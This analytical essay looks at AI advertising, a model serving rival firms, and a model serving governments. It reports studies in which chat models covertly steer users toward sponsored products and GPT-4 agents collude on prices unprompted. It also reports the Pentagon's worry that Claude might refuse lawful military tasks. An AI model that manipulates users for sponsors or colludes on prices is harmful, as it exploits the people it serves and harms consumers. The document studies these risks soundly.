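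OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had similar doubts. He called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" in October 2024, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*. By November 2025 he was no longer entirely opposed, but he said it would be "catastrophic" to let companies pay for a higher place in recommendations.

OpenAI published its principles for advertising on 16 January 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, and began showing ads in the United States on 9 February. The ads appear to adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers, that they are always labelled and separate from answers, and that advertisers never see conversations. At launch, OpenAI kept ads away from health, mental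 health and politics. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

The business grew quickly, reaching $1 billion in annualised revenue by 31 August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns by 21 October. But AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* cites an estimate of about 60,000 active advertisers in early October.

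OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a relevance-weighted, second-price auction for the space below an answer. Suppose the system scores each ad by multiplying its bid per click by the chance of a click. An advertiser that bids $5 with a 2% chance scores 10 cents, and one that bids $3 with a 5% chance scores 15 cents. The second wins and pays $2 per click, just enough to match its rival's score. The weighting helps users because an ad that interests them can beat one with a higher bid, although a click shows only that the ad looked interesting.

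What advertisers pay for has also changed. Early buyers paid about $60 per 1,000 views, so OpenAI earned about 6 cents per view whatever the answer above the ad said. By August, most campaigns were bidding for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases. At $4 a click, an answer that raised the chance of a click by one percentage point would bring in another 4 cents on average. Payment by results therefore gives OpenAI a new financial reason to tilt its answers, which it must resist to keep its promise of separating answers from ads.

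Advertisers on ChatGPT would find it hard to directly buy answers slanted in their favor, because they see only totals such as views, clicks and sales. OpenAI does not plan to show them the prompts behind their ads, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*. The bank in the earlier example, by contrast, could see the profile feature it was paying for.

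Users can't verify the promise either. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users have no access to the training, which might have favoured one product over another. In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but those measures would also stay steady if answers had become worse in ways that nobody noticed. None of this is evidence that OpenAI has broken its promise.

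However, the boundary between ads and answers has become harder to see. According to AdExchanger, ads used to appear in a shaded box with an unmissable "sponsored" label, but now they have no box and the label is off to one side. OpenAI maintains that its ads remain distinct from answers. In September it began testing sponsored agents, which chat with the user on behalf of a brand. Digiday's *OpenAI’s new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation* reports that businesses can now also publish such an agent without paying for placement.

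A harder case is dots, an OpenAI assistant that makes suggestions without being asked and can buy things for its user. In December 2026, Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant* reported that the company was focusing on the unpaid experience for now and did not use information from dots to target ads. If an assistant makes the choice itself, an ad beside its answer may do little for a sponsor, who would want to influence the choice instead.

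### What rival companies chose

In February 2026, Anthropic announced that its assistant would carry no advertising. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant with advertisers has a reason to look for something to sell her, even if advice about stress or habits would help her most. Anthropic argues that ads kept separate from the answers would still reward longer conversations, when the most useful exchange might be short. OpenAI's principles address this worry by stating that the company does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

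Anthropic makes its money from business contracts and subscriptions, so it gives up less by refusing ads than a company with a much larger free audience would. It acknowledges that advertising has benefits and that other companies may reasonably decide differently. It also says it will explain its reasons if it needs to revisit its no-ads policy.

Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials mocking ads in chatbots offer a rough test of whether users will switch assistants. AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* reports that daily downloads of Claude rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of 225,000 in mid-February. Any popular commercial might have had that effect, and the downloads do not show how many people stopped using ChatGPT. At most, they suggest that people respond to ads in chatbots when they know about them.

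Microsoft shows ads in its assistant, Copilot. *AdsWorldEngine* (2026) describes a system that looks for moments when an ad is unlikely to harm the user's experience and then selects the ads. In a 20-day experiment on Copilot, the system increased revenue per thousand by 22% and ad coverage by 74%. Google's advertising reports also cover its AI search features, and give advertisers an approximation of what the user wanted instead of her exact words.

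### Selling influence over the wording

An auction could also sell influence over the answer itself. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) cites one such proposal, *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* by Dütting and co-authors, in which advertisers compete through their language models to influence each token.

A simple version blends the advertisers' models in proportion to their bids. Suppose an airline's model gives the word "fly" a probability of 80% and a hotel chain's model gives it 20%. If the airline bids $3 and the hotel chain $1, the blended probability is

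(3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) / 4 = 65%.

If the hotel chain raises its bid to $3, the probability falls to 50%. Neither advertiser has to price every possible sentence, because its model represents its preferences and its bid indicates how strong they are.

Nobody in this auction bids on the reader's behalf. That may be acceptable for text that everyone recognises as an advertisement, but someone who asks a question needs some protection. The platform could add a model trained to help users and give it a fixed weight, say 4. With the original bids, this model would have half of the total weight, and if it gave "fly" a probability of 10%, the blended probability would be 37.5%. Advertisers could dilute its influence by paying more. If both doubled their bids, its share would drop to a third. The platform would also choose the helpful model's weight, whereas in CAGE, the bidding method described earlier,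 the user set the weights.

### Experiments on sponsored answers

Companies can already influence answers without an auction by instructing the model to promote a product. A shop that builds an assistant on someone else's model could do this, since the shop's instructions usually rank above the user's. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test of 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative when the business deploying them gently encouraged it.

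*Just Ask for a Table* repeated the test on ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, with 100 trials per model in each experiment. It also tested defences that require no technical skill. The most effective was a short addition to the user's prompt, which cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on the open-source models and to zero on OpenAI's. Adding it takes almost no effort, but users are unlikely to do so unless they suspect they need it.

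The best evidence on how people respond comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, and secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

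Afterwards, participants named any books they thought the system had favoured. The last column in the table gives the average share of those books that were sponsored, counting zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

| Arrangement | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
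| Chat model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

On the search page, people chose sponsored books no more often than chance would predict. Moving to a chat made little difference unless the model argued for those books. The five models were about equally persuasive. Much of their success seems to have come from describing the alternatives unenthusiastically or with caveats, which a "Sponsored" label on the favoured book doesn't reveal.

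Salvi and colleagues conclude that such labels are far from sufficient. The 5.7-point difference between the labelled and unlabelled versions was not statistically significant, but the standard errors are also compatible with a reduction of about 12 points. The labelled version ran two weeks after the unlabelled one, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Labels could therefore help more than the result suggests, though more than half of the people who saw them still chose a sponsored book.

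These figures can replace the guesses in the kettle example. If each sponsored choice earns the company $3, open persuasion brings in an average of $1.84 per user. About 22% of users noticed a bias. If all of them left, and each departure cost the company $20, it would lose an average of $4.46 per user. Persuasion is therefore profitable if fewer than about 41% of those who notice leave. Hiding the persuasion barely changes this threshold, because it reduces both sponsored choices and detection. Mass departures seem unlikely, because participants who chatted were more satisfied than those who searched, even when the model was steering them.

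It is less clear how much the steering harmed them. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants $1 in place of the book, those in the persuasion groups kept the book about as often as the others. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5% of the participants in the persuasion groups switched to the cash, compared with about 1% in the search group. Salvi and colleagues infer that the models had genuinely convinced the participants. The participants may also have lost little, since one popular novel can replace another and they weren't spending their own money. A biased mortgage recommendation could cost a borrower far more and might be no easier to notice.

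### Who pays for free access

OpenAI defends advertising mainly by arguing that it pays for people who would not pay themselves. Benji Shomair, who runs the company's advertising business, told an industry audience that OpenAI's mission of benefiting everyone "actually requires" an advertising business. The R Street Institute's *Limiting Advertising on AI Platforms Would Be a Mistake* likewise argues that restricting advertising would raise paywalls.

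This is a strong argument for people with little money. Suppose an honest answer is worth $10 to a user who cannot afford a subscription. If tilting the answer toward an advertiser makes it worth $4 less to her, she is still $6 better off than with no assistant. Many people seem willing to accept this trade. In *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026), consumers preferred an advertising-supported service as a compromise between free and subscription versions. But subscribers to the more expensive plans see no ads, so any harm from advertising falls mainly on those who pay least.

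So far, advertising brings in little money per user. A billion dollars a year, divided among the billion people who used ChatGPT each week in August, is about $1 each, while a Go subscription costs $96 a year. Revenue per user could rise considerably, because many of those people saw no ads. They either subscribed to an ad-free plan or lived where OpenAI had not yet introduced ads.

It may not rise if the ads sell too little. *Reklama w ChatGPT daje sklepom w USA o 64 proc. mniej przychodu*, a Polish news report, describes a working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze that used data from 102 online shops. Among American visitors, a visit from a ChatGPT ad brought in $0.89 on average, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad. Of the 87 shops that bought both kinds of ad, 73 sold nothing through ChatGPT ads, despite 18,726 visits. The shops chose whether to advertise,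 and a single shop made 66% of the sales from ChatGPT ads, so the averages could be quite different for another group of shops.

Poor sales are consistent with OpenAI's promise, because an assistant that recommended its sponsors would probably send them people who were more likely to buy. Poor sales also make the promise more expensive to keep. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, participants bought more than twice as many sponsored books when the assistant argued for them as when it only listed them first.

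## One model serving competing firms

The shops that advertise in ChatGPT compete for the same buyers. Businesses that pay for AI models are often rivals too, and most of them buy from the same two developers.

Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports figures from Ramp, an American company that handles business payments. In October 2026, 44.8% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, the AI unit of the rocket company SpaceX. Only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% of the businesses, or half of those that bought AI, must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. If we picked two AI-buying businesses at random, both would be Anthropic customers about 62% of the time.

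According to Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts any payment for AI during the month. These businesses are Ramp's own customers, not a random sample. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September. This figure also seems to come from Ramp, so "all businesses" is probably too broad. Payments also don't show which model a business used, or for what.

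In Ramp's data, 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive, and Kharazian describes them as mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department, and customer service for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. If developers prioritize the uses that bring in the most revenue, they have far more reason to improve the code a model writes than its replies to benefit claimants.

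Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public share sale, describes the seller's side. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. They included more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, so many of them must compete with each other. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue between January and September, but none provided more than 10%. No customer therefore has as much influence over Anthropic as Medicare has over hospitals.

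### How a shared agent can raise prices

Rivals that share an agent may charge cartel prices. *Common Marketing Agency as a Device for Facilitating Collusion* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1985) models firms that independently choose a marketing agent, set their own prices and decide how to pay the agent. In one equilibrium, every firm charges the collusive price, although the firms never agree to do so.

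Suppose two companies make similar kettles. If one charges p dollars above cost and its rival charges r dollars above cost, the first sells 12 − 2p + r thousand kettles a month.

| Situation | Margin per kettle | Monthly profit of each maker |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete | $4 | $32,000 |
| Both charge the collusive price | $6 | $36,000 |
| One undercuts the collusive price | $4.50 and $6 | $40,500 and $27,000 |

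Without a shared agent, each maker gains $4,500 by undercutting the collusive price, at least until its rival responds.

Now suppose that both makers hire the same sales agent. Each pays the agent its whole $6 margin on every kettle as commission, and charges the agent a fixed $36,000 a month for the right to sell. The agent collects $72,000 and pays out $72,000. (For simplicity, its own costs are zero.)

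If one maker cuts its margin to $4.50, the agent earns $40,500 from that maker's kettles but only $27,000 from the rival's, a total of $67,500. After paying the rival's $36,000, the agent has $31,500 left, which is the most the first maker can now charge. Undercutting therefore costs that maker $4,500. In general, each maker receives the joint profit minus the rival's fixed charge. Because it cannot change that charge, it does best by maximising the joint profit.

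Bernheim and Whinston describe this as competing firms "selling out" to a single agent, which also controls some of the marketing. Because the agent earns the full margin on both brands, it has no reason to spend money luring buyers from one to the other. The firms could tie the agent's pay to its marketing decisions as well as to sales, but in this equilibrium they choose not to.

In the example, the result holds only if each maker sees which agent its rival has hired before setting a price. Otherwise a maker could hire a different agent, charge $4.50 against the rival's $6 and earn $40,500. The agent must also take both brands or neither. If it could drop one, and buyers could then get only the other, it would earn up to $54,000. Neither maker could then charge the agent more than $18,000, so both would prefer to compete.

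Kettle buyers lose $28,000 a month, while the makers gain $8,000 between them. The buyers pay $2 more on each of 12,000 kettles and go without another 4,000 that they would have bought at the lower price. They pay the makers but offer the agent nothing, so they are outside the bargain.

AI developers seldom work on these terms. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it expects most of its revenue to keep coming from usage fees. If an AI company earned 10 cents in usage fees on each kettle sold, it would receive $1,600 a month when the makers compete and $1,200 when they collude, so it would prefer them to compete.

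A small commission also raises margins much less than a full one. If each maker pays the agent a share s of its margin and still recovers the agent's earnings through the fixed charge, the equilibrium margin is 12/(3 − s) dollars. A 10% commission raises the margin only from $4 to $4.14. The collusion result is therefore a greater concern for an AI assistant that sells rival brands for a large commission than for a model that rival companies pay for by the word.

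### Sharing software, data or an aim

Competing firms can use the same pricing tool without tying its reward to their joint profit. American landlords used RealPage software that recommended rents using private data from competing landlords. The US Department of Justice and several states sued the company in August 2024. In November 2025, the Department and RealPage proposed a settlement that would bar the software from using rivals' private data to recommend current rents, and allow training on such data only when it is at least a year old. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, and landlords can keep using the software.

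An American appeals court made a similar distinction in August 2025 in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a case about Las Vegas hotels. The hotels had each bought the same pricing software, but nobody claimed that it passed one hotel's confidential data to another. The court held that buying the same software did not by itself restrain trade.

Calder-Wang and Kim (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, compared actual rents with those that landlords would set if each maximised its own profit. Coordination among landlords fitted the data better, and they estimated that it added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected flat, though this figure depends on their model of how tenants choose flats. They also found that landlords using the software cut rents faster when demand fell, so some of its effect came from better pricing rather than coordination.

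Pricing software sold to competing firms can hurt consumers even when the software company pools no data and does not help its clients collude. In *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, Harrington (2022) models a developer that designs a pricing algorithm to maximize its own earnings from sales to rival firms. The algorithm makes prices respond more strongly to changes in demand. Competition is no weaker, but industry profits rise and consumers are worse off.

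Language models can also set high prices without being told to. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival firms in a simulated market. Each copy saw past prices and its own results, and could leave notes for its next decision. The copies could not talk to each other, and their instructions did not mention collusion, but they soon set prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the instructions greatly affected how far above that level prices rose. The models' written plans often mentioned avoiding price wars.

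In the kettle example, a maker that undercuts its rival gains $4,500 in the first month. If the rival then returns to the competitive price for good, the undercutter loses $4,000 in every later month. A seller that looks more than a month or so ahead therefore has reason not to undercut, with or without a shared agent. Fish and colleagues' models seem to have acted on similar reasoning. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), models that sold several goods avoided competing in another way, by dividing the market so that each concentrated on different goods.

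These experiments used simulated buyers and models that are now old. They also don't show that prices were high because the sellers used the same model, since two different models might avoid price wars equally well. A better test would compare sellers that share a model with otherwise identical sellers that use different ones.

| What rivals share | How it could raise prices | What might prevent it |
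|---|---|---|
| The same model | Both copies are reluctant to start a price war | Different models or instructions |
| Private data | Each price reflects what rivals are about to do | Keeping customers' data separate |
| The agent's aim | The agent earns more when joint profit rises | Paying it for use instead of by commission |

Keeping data separate, as the RealPage settlement requires, would have made no difference in Fish and colleagues' simulation, because each copy of the model needed only its rival's past prices, which real firms can usually see publicly.

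### When one customer's gain is another's loss

The hospital and the bank in the earlier examples each ignore what an improvement to the model is worth to the other. Two competing banks have even less reason to pay for a shared improvement. Suppose a better base model would cost $3 million. If only one bank had it, that bank would gain $5 million, mostly by attracting the other's customers. If both had it, neither would attract the other's customers, so each would gain only $1 million, while their customers would gain $6 million from better service. The banks would not pay for the improvement even under a joint contract, because together they would gain only $2 million. But either bank would pay $3 million for a customised version that the other could not use.

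Rivalry also changes the contest for scarce computing capacity. Suppose a block of capacity would bring either bank $10,000, and the bank without it would lose $4,000 of business. Each bank would then be $14,000 better off getting the capacity than losing it to its rival, so competitive bidding pushes the price up to $14,000. The developer collects that amount, and both banks end up $4,000 worse off than if the capacity had never been for sale. Preferential technical support would have the same effect if it let one bank launch its products before the other.

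Customers may be willing to pay for confidentiality. A bank that asks a model to review a planned price cut does not want its rival to benefit from the conversation. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* lists data retention issues with Anthropic's Fable model among the possible reasons for the company's weaker third quarter. It also lists disappointing models and a strong rival, so we cannot tell how many customers left because of data retention.

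Keeping customers' records separate, however carefully, doesn't settle what the developer itself may learn from them. A developer that sells its own products can see which uses of its model are growing and may decide to enter the same business. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September came through its cloud partners, Amazon and Google, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). Both partners also sell their own models.

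### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor, an AI coding tool, lets programmers choose among models from several developers. By 2026, some of those developers sold competing tools. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules among the rivals that SpaceX wanted to challenge when it agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion. SpaceX already owned xAI, which makes the Grok models.

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, proposed 12 November as the final day, and said it would provide no new models in the meantime. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner, and that OpenAI could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It cites a contract that Twitter broke after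 Elon Musk bought the company, and Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms by training on data from OpenAI's models.

Here the customer took the hidden action, since OpenAI could not easily tell whether SpaceX was using a model's answers to write software or to train a competitor. A supplier that fears its model's answers will be used to train a competitor has reason to refuse even a customer that pays well.

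OpenAI may instead have wanted to weaken a competitor. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) says the withdrawal turned access to models into "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex. But OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years, and continued to after Codex began competing with it. The change of owner prompted the withdrawal, which fits OpenAI's explanation but also fits a fear of strengthening a rival, since SpaceX was both a distrusted partner and a developer of competing models.

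The profit from such a withdrawal depends on where the users go. Suppose OpenAI earns $3 a month from a programmer who uses its models through Cursor and $10 from one who uses Codex. If OpenAI cut off Cursor, it would gain $7 a month for each programmer who moved to Codex and lose $3 for each who stayed with Cursor and used another developer's model. OpenAI would come out ahead only if more than 30% of the programmers moved to Codex.

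Most of Cursor's users had little reason to move. Co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI accounted for only about 5% of Cursor's model traffic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026). Programmers could also have bought access directly from OpenAI and connected it to Cursor, though this would not have covered autocomplete or background agents.

OpenAI never cut off access to its models. On 12 November it extended access but gave no new end date, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). The agreement strengthens protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs.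 Neither company disclosed the financial terms (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*).

If distrust had been the real obstacle, OpenAI would want stronger protections. But the companies have not described the protections, so outsiders cannot judge whether they changed much. Clubic relays unconfirmed suggestions from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its own share sale and that SpaceX hoped to rent computing capacity to OpenAI.

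In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026). SpaceX also offers Claude in its coding tool and competes with it through Grok. Either company can end the capacity agreement on 90 days' notice, which may discourage each from mistreating the other. A small business that depends on one developer has no similar leverage.

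### What competition between developers can limit

Businesses that can easily change suppliers have less to fear from favouritism or a sudden loss of access. A developer that neglected a large bank, for example, would risk losing it as a customer. Kharazian reports in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* that switching between models is getting easier, and that customers have the stronger bargaining position in the contracts he has heard about. In October 2026, the average price of a million tokens fell by 21% in Ramp's data, and the share of businesses paying SpaceXAI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%.

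Firms can also avoid this problem by building on open-weight models. Cursor built its coding model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, Cursor later told two committees of the US Congress that it would explore dropping Chinese models, so political pressure can limit which open-weight models firms use.

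Many firms have not prepared to switch AI suppliers. ITPro cites a poll of 500 American executives by the automation company Zapier, in which 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut down the next day. Zapier sells tools that connect different suppliers' software, so it stands to benefit from concern about relying on one supplier. A business that could not change models overnight might also be able to do so easily over several months.

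Buying from several AI developers does not stop a firm from sharing suppliers with its rivals. If two banks each buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI, they share two suppliers instead of one. Having a second supplier protects each bank if it loses the other, but it does little to prevent similar pricing if both banks ask the same model what to charge.

Competition between agents does not prevent the collusion in Bernheim and Whinston's model either. In the kettle example, the shared agent already earns nothing, as it would if many agents competed for the work, yet buyers still pay the $6 margin. The makers could switch to separate agents at any time, but each would earn $4,000 a month less.

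## One model serving rival governments

A bank that dislikes how an AI company treats it can cancel its contract. A government can also fine the company, forbid it to sell to certain buyers or order it to supply its model. A state that buys a model is therefore both a delegated principal, like the bank, and an intrinsic one, like the data protection authority. The company can decline to sell to the state but must still obey its laws while it has staff, property or customers there.

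In early 2026, the United States used or considered most of these powers in a dispute with Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Days before he acted against the company, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with the company.

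The order to contractors differs from the earlier examples, in which no principal could change what the others offered. Suppose a defence ministry pays a developer $100 million a year, and the ministry's contractors pay it $600 million for work unrelated to defence. The developer loses $100 million if the ministry cancels only its own contract, but $700 million if the ministry can make the contractors leave as well.

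### When two states compete for one developer

Whether a developer gains from rivalry between states depends on how much those states can punish the developer. Suppose it can give a new capability to State A or to State B, but not to both, because each insists that the other go without. The capability is worth $10 million to either state and costs nothing to supply. If only State A is interested, the developer will accept an offer of almost nothing. If both states compete with money alone, they bid the price up to $10 million.

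Suppose each state can also penalize a developer that does not supply it. The developer accepts the better offer and suffers the other state's penalty. Supplying neither state would be worse, because both would penalize it.

| Penalty from State A | Penalty from State B | State supplied | Developer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | Either | $10 million |
| $4 million | $4 million | Either | $6 million |
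| $15 million | $15 million | Either | −$5 million |
| $50 million | $4 million | A | −$4 million |

With equal penalties, rivalry helps the developer as long as the penalty is less than the $10 million the winner pays. In the last row, State A pays nothing because even a $10 million bid from State B could not make up for State A's penalty.

American developers are probably closest to the last row. The United States can reach their offices, staff and bank accounts, while China can do little more than close its market to them. If so, the American government doesn't have to outbid China for their loyalty, and the absence of Chinese government contracts is little evidence of what China would pay.

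A state's threat is weaker if carrying it out would hurt the state too. After the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, it kept using the company's model, Claude, in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. A government that relies on a model may be unable to punish the supplier fully until it has a replacement.

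### Contracts, exclusions and national versions

The Pentagon had other suppliers. In June and July 2025, it gave OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic contracts worth up to $200 million each.

Developers exclude some customers by country. OpenAI began blocking access by programmers in China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies that are majority-owned by firms from countries it does not serve, including China, no matter where those companies are located.

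They also exclude some uses, though fewer than before. In January 2024, OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" from its usage policies. In February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Both changes came before the Pentagon contracts. That timing is consistent with the companies preparing to win government work, but doesn't prove it.

Some states get their own versions of a model. Anthropic supplied the American government with one called ClaudeGov. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes early deployments of "military-tuned" models across the Pentagon. These versions resemble the fine-tuned copies that businesses buy.

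Some governments regulate what a model may tell the public. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require services offered to its public to uphold "core socialist values". A developer can meet such a rule by training the model to comply or by filtering its answers. But if the developer releases the model's weights, others can train the compliance out. The search company Perplexity did this in 2025 with R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and published the modified model.

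### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The fullest public record of a state bargaining with a developer over permitted uses comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Accounts differ on when the department began using Claude. A court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) puts it in 2024. Anthropic's account is that use began in March 2025, under a usage policy written for government.

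The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted Claude on its internal platform, GenAI.mil. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models* (2026) reports that the department objected to a clause against using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to build autonomous weapons, and asked for wording that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic later told a court it had agreed to drop every restriction except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

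The Pentagon held that it must be free to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not decide how the military operates. WFMD reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is right, the two sides disagreed less about what the military would do with Claude than about who should decide.

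Each side has a reasonable argument. Voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon, but they cannot vote on Anthropic's terms of service. A commander also needs to know in advance whether a system will work. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for a think tank that supports the administration's position, argues that a company may decline the government's business but creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

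In Anthropic's favour, a supplier is normally free to say which uses of its product are unsafe, and a buyer that objects can go elsewhere. The people most at risk from surveillance or a mistaken attack are also not parties to the contract. A contract that allows "all lawful uses" gives them no protection beyond existing law, which may have been written before such uses were possible.

The two sides still describe the restrictions differently. In November 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are much broader than the two bans in Anthropic's account. The accounts may differ because Michael was describing the company's standing terms, while Anthropic was describing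 its final offer.

### Two laws and two court rulings

On 27 February 2026, after talks failed, Trump and Hegseth announced their measures. In early March, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Measures challenged | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and the orders to agencies and contractors | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
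| First ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the measures for the time being | 8 April: court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic wins | 25 September: Pentagon wins, 2–1 |

The early rulings weighed the same interests differently. In California, Lin (2026) wrote that her order neither required the Pentagon to use Claude nor stopped it from switching suppliers. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges in Washington compared "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in military purchasing during a war.

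In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that the government had banned defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, "even if unrelated to the military". Lin found that the government had punished the company for publicly criticising it. She also saw a contradiction in the government proposing to compel Anthropic's help and then calling the company a national security danger. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* adds that Lin thought the Pentagon's risk assessment was based on a misunderstanding of how the technology works, which Anthropic could have explained if asked.

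The appeals court in Washington took a different view of the Pentagon's motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude would "fail to engage". Claude had already declined some requests from government users.

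This is a hidden-action problem. The Pentagon can test a model, but it cannot observe every choice made in training, and a refusal that never appeared in tests might occur in combat. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov after deployment. Anthropic had also resolved the earlier refusals. The majority still thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

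Every developer trains its own models, so this reasoning could apply to any of them. Lin similarly wrote that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The majority would presumably answer that Anthropic had announced limits it was prepared to enforce. But a rule that treats announced limits as a risk gives developers a reason to keep quiet about theirs, which would leave the Pentagon knowing less about its suppliers.

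Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress wrote the law to counter threats such as foreign sabotage, and that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the label.

The rulings concern different laws, so they conflict less than they seem to. Under them, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' defence work, but the broader attempt to cut contractors off from Anthropic altogether has failed in court. In the example above, the developer would lose the ministry's $100 million but keep the $600 million from unrelated work.

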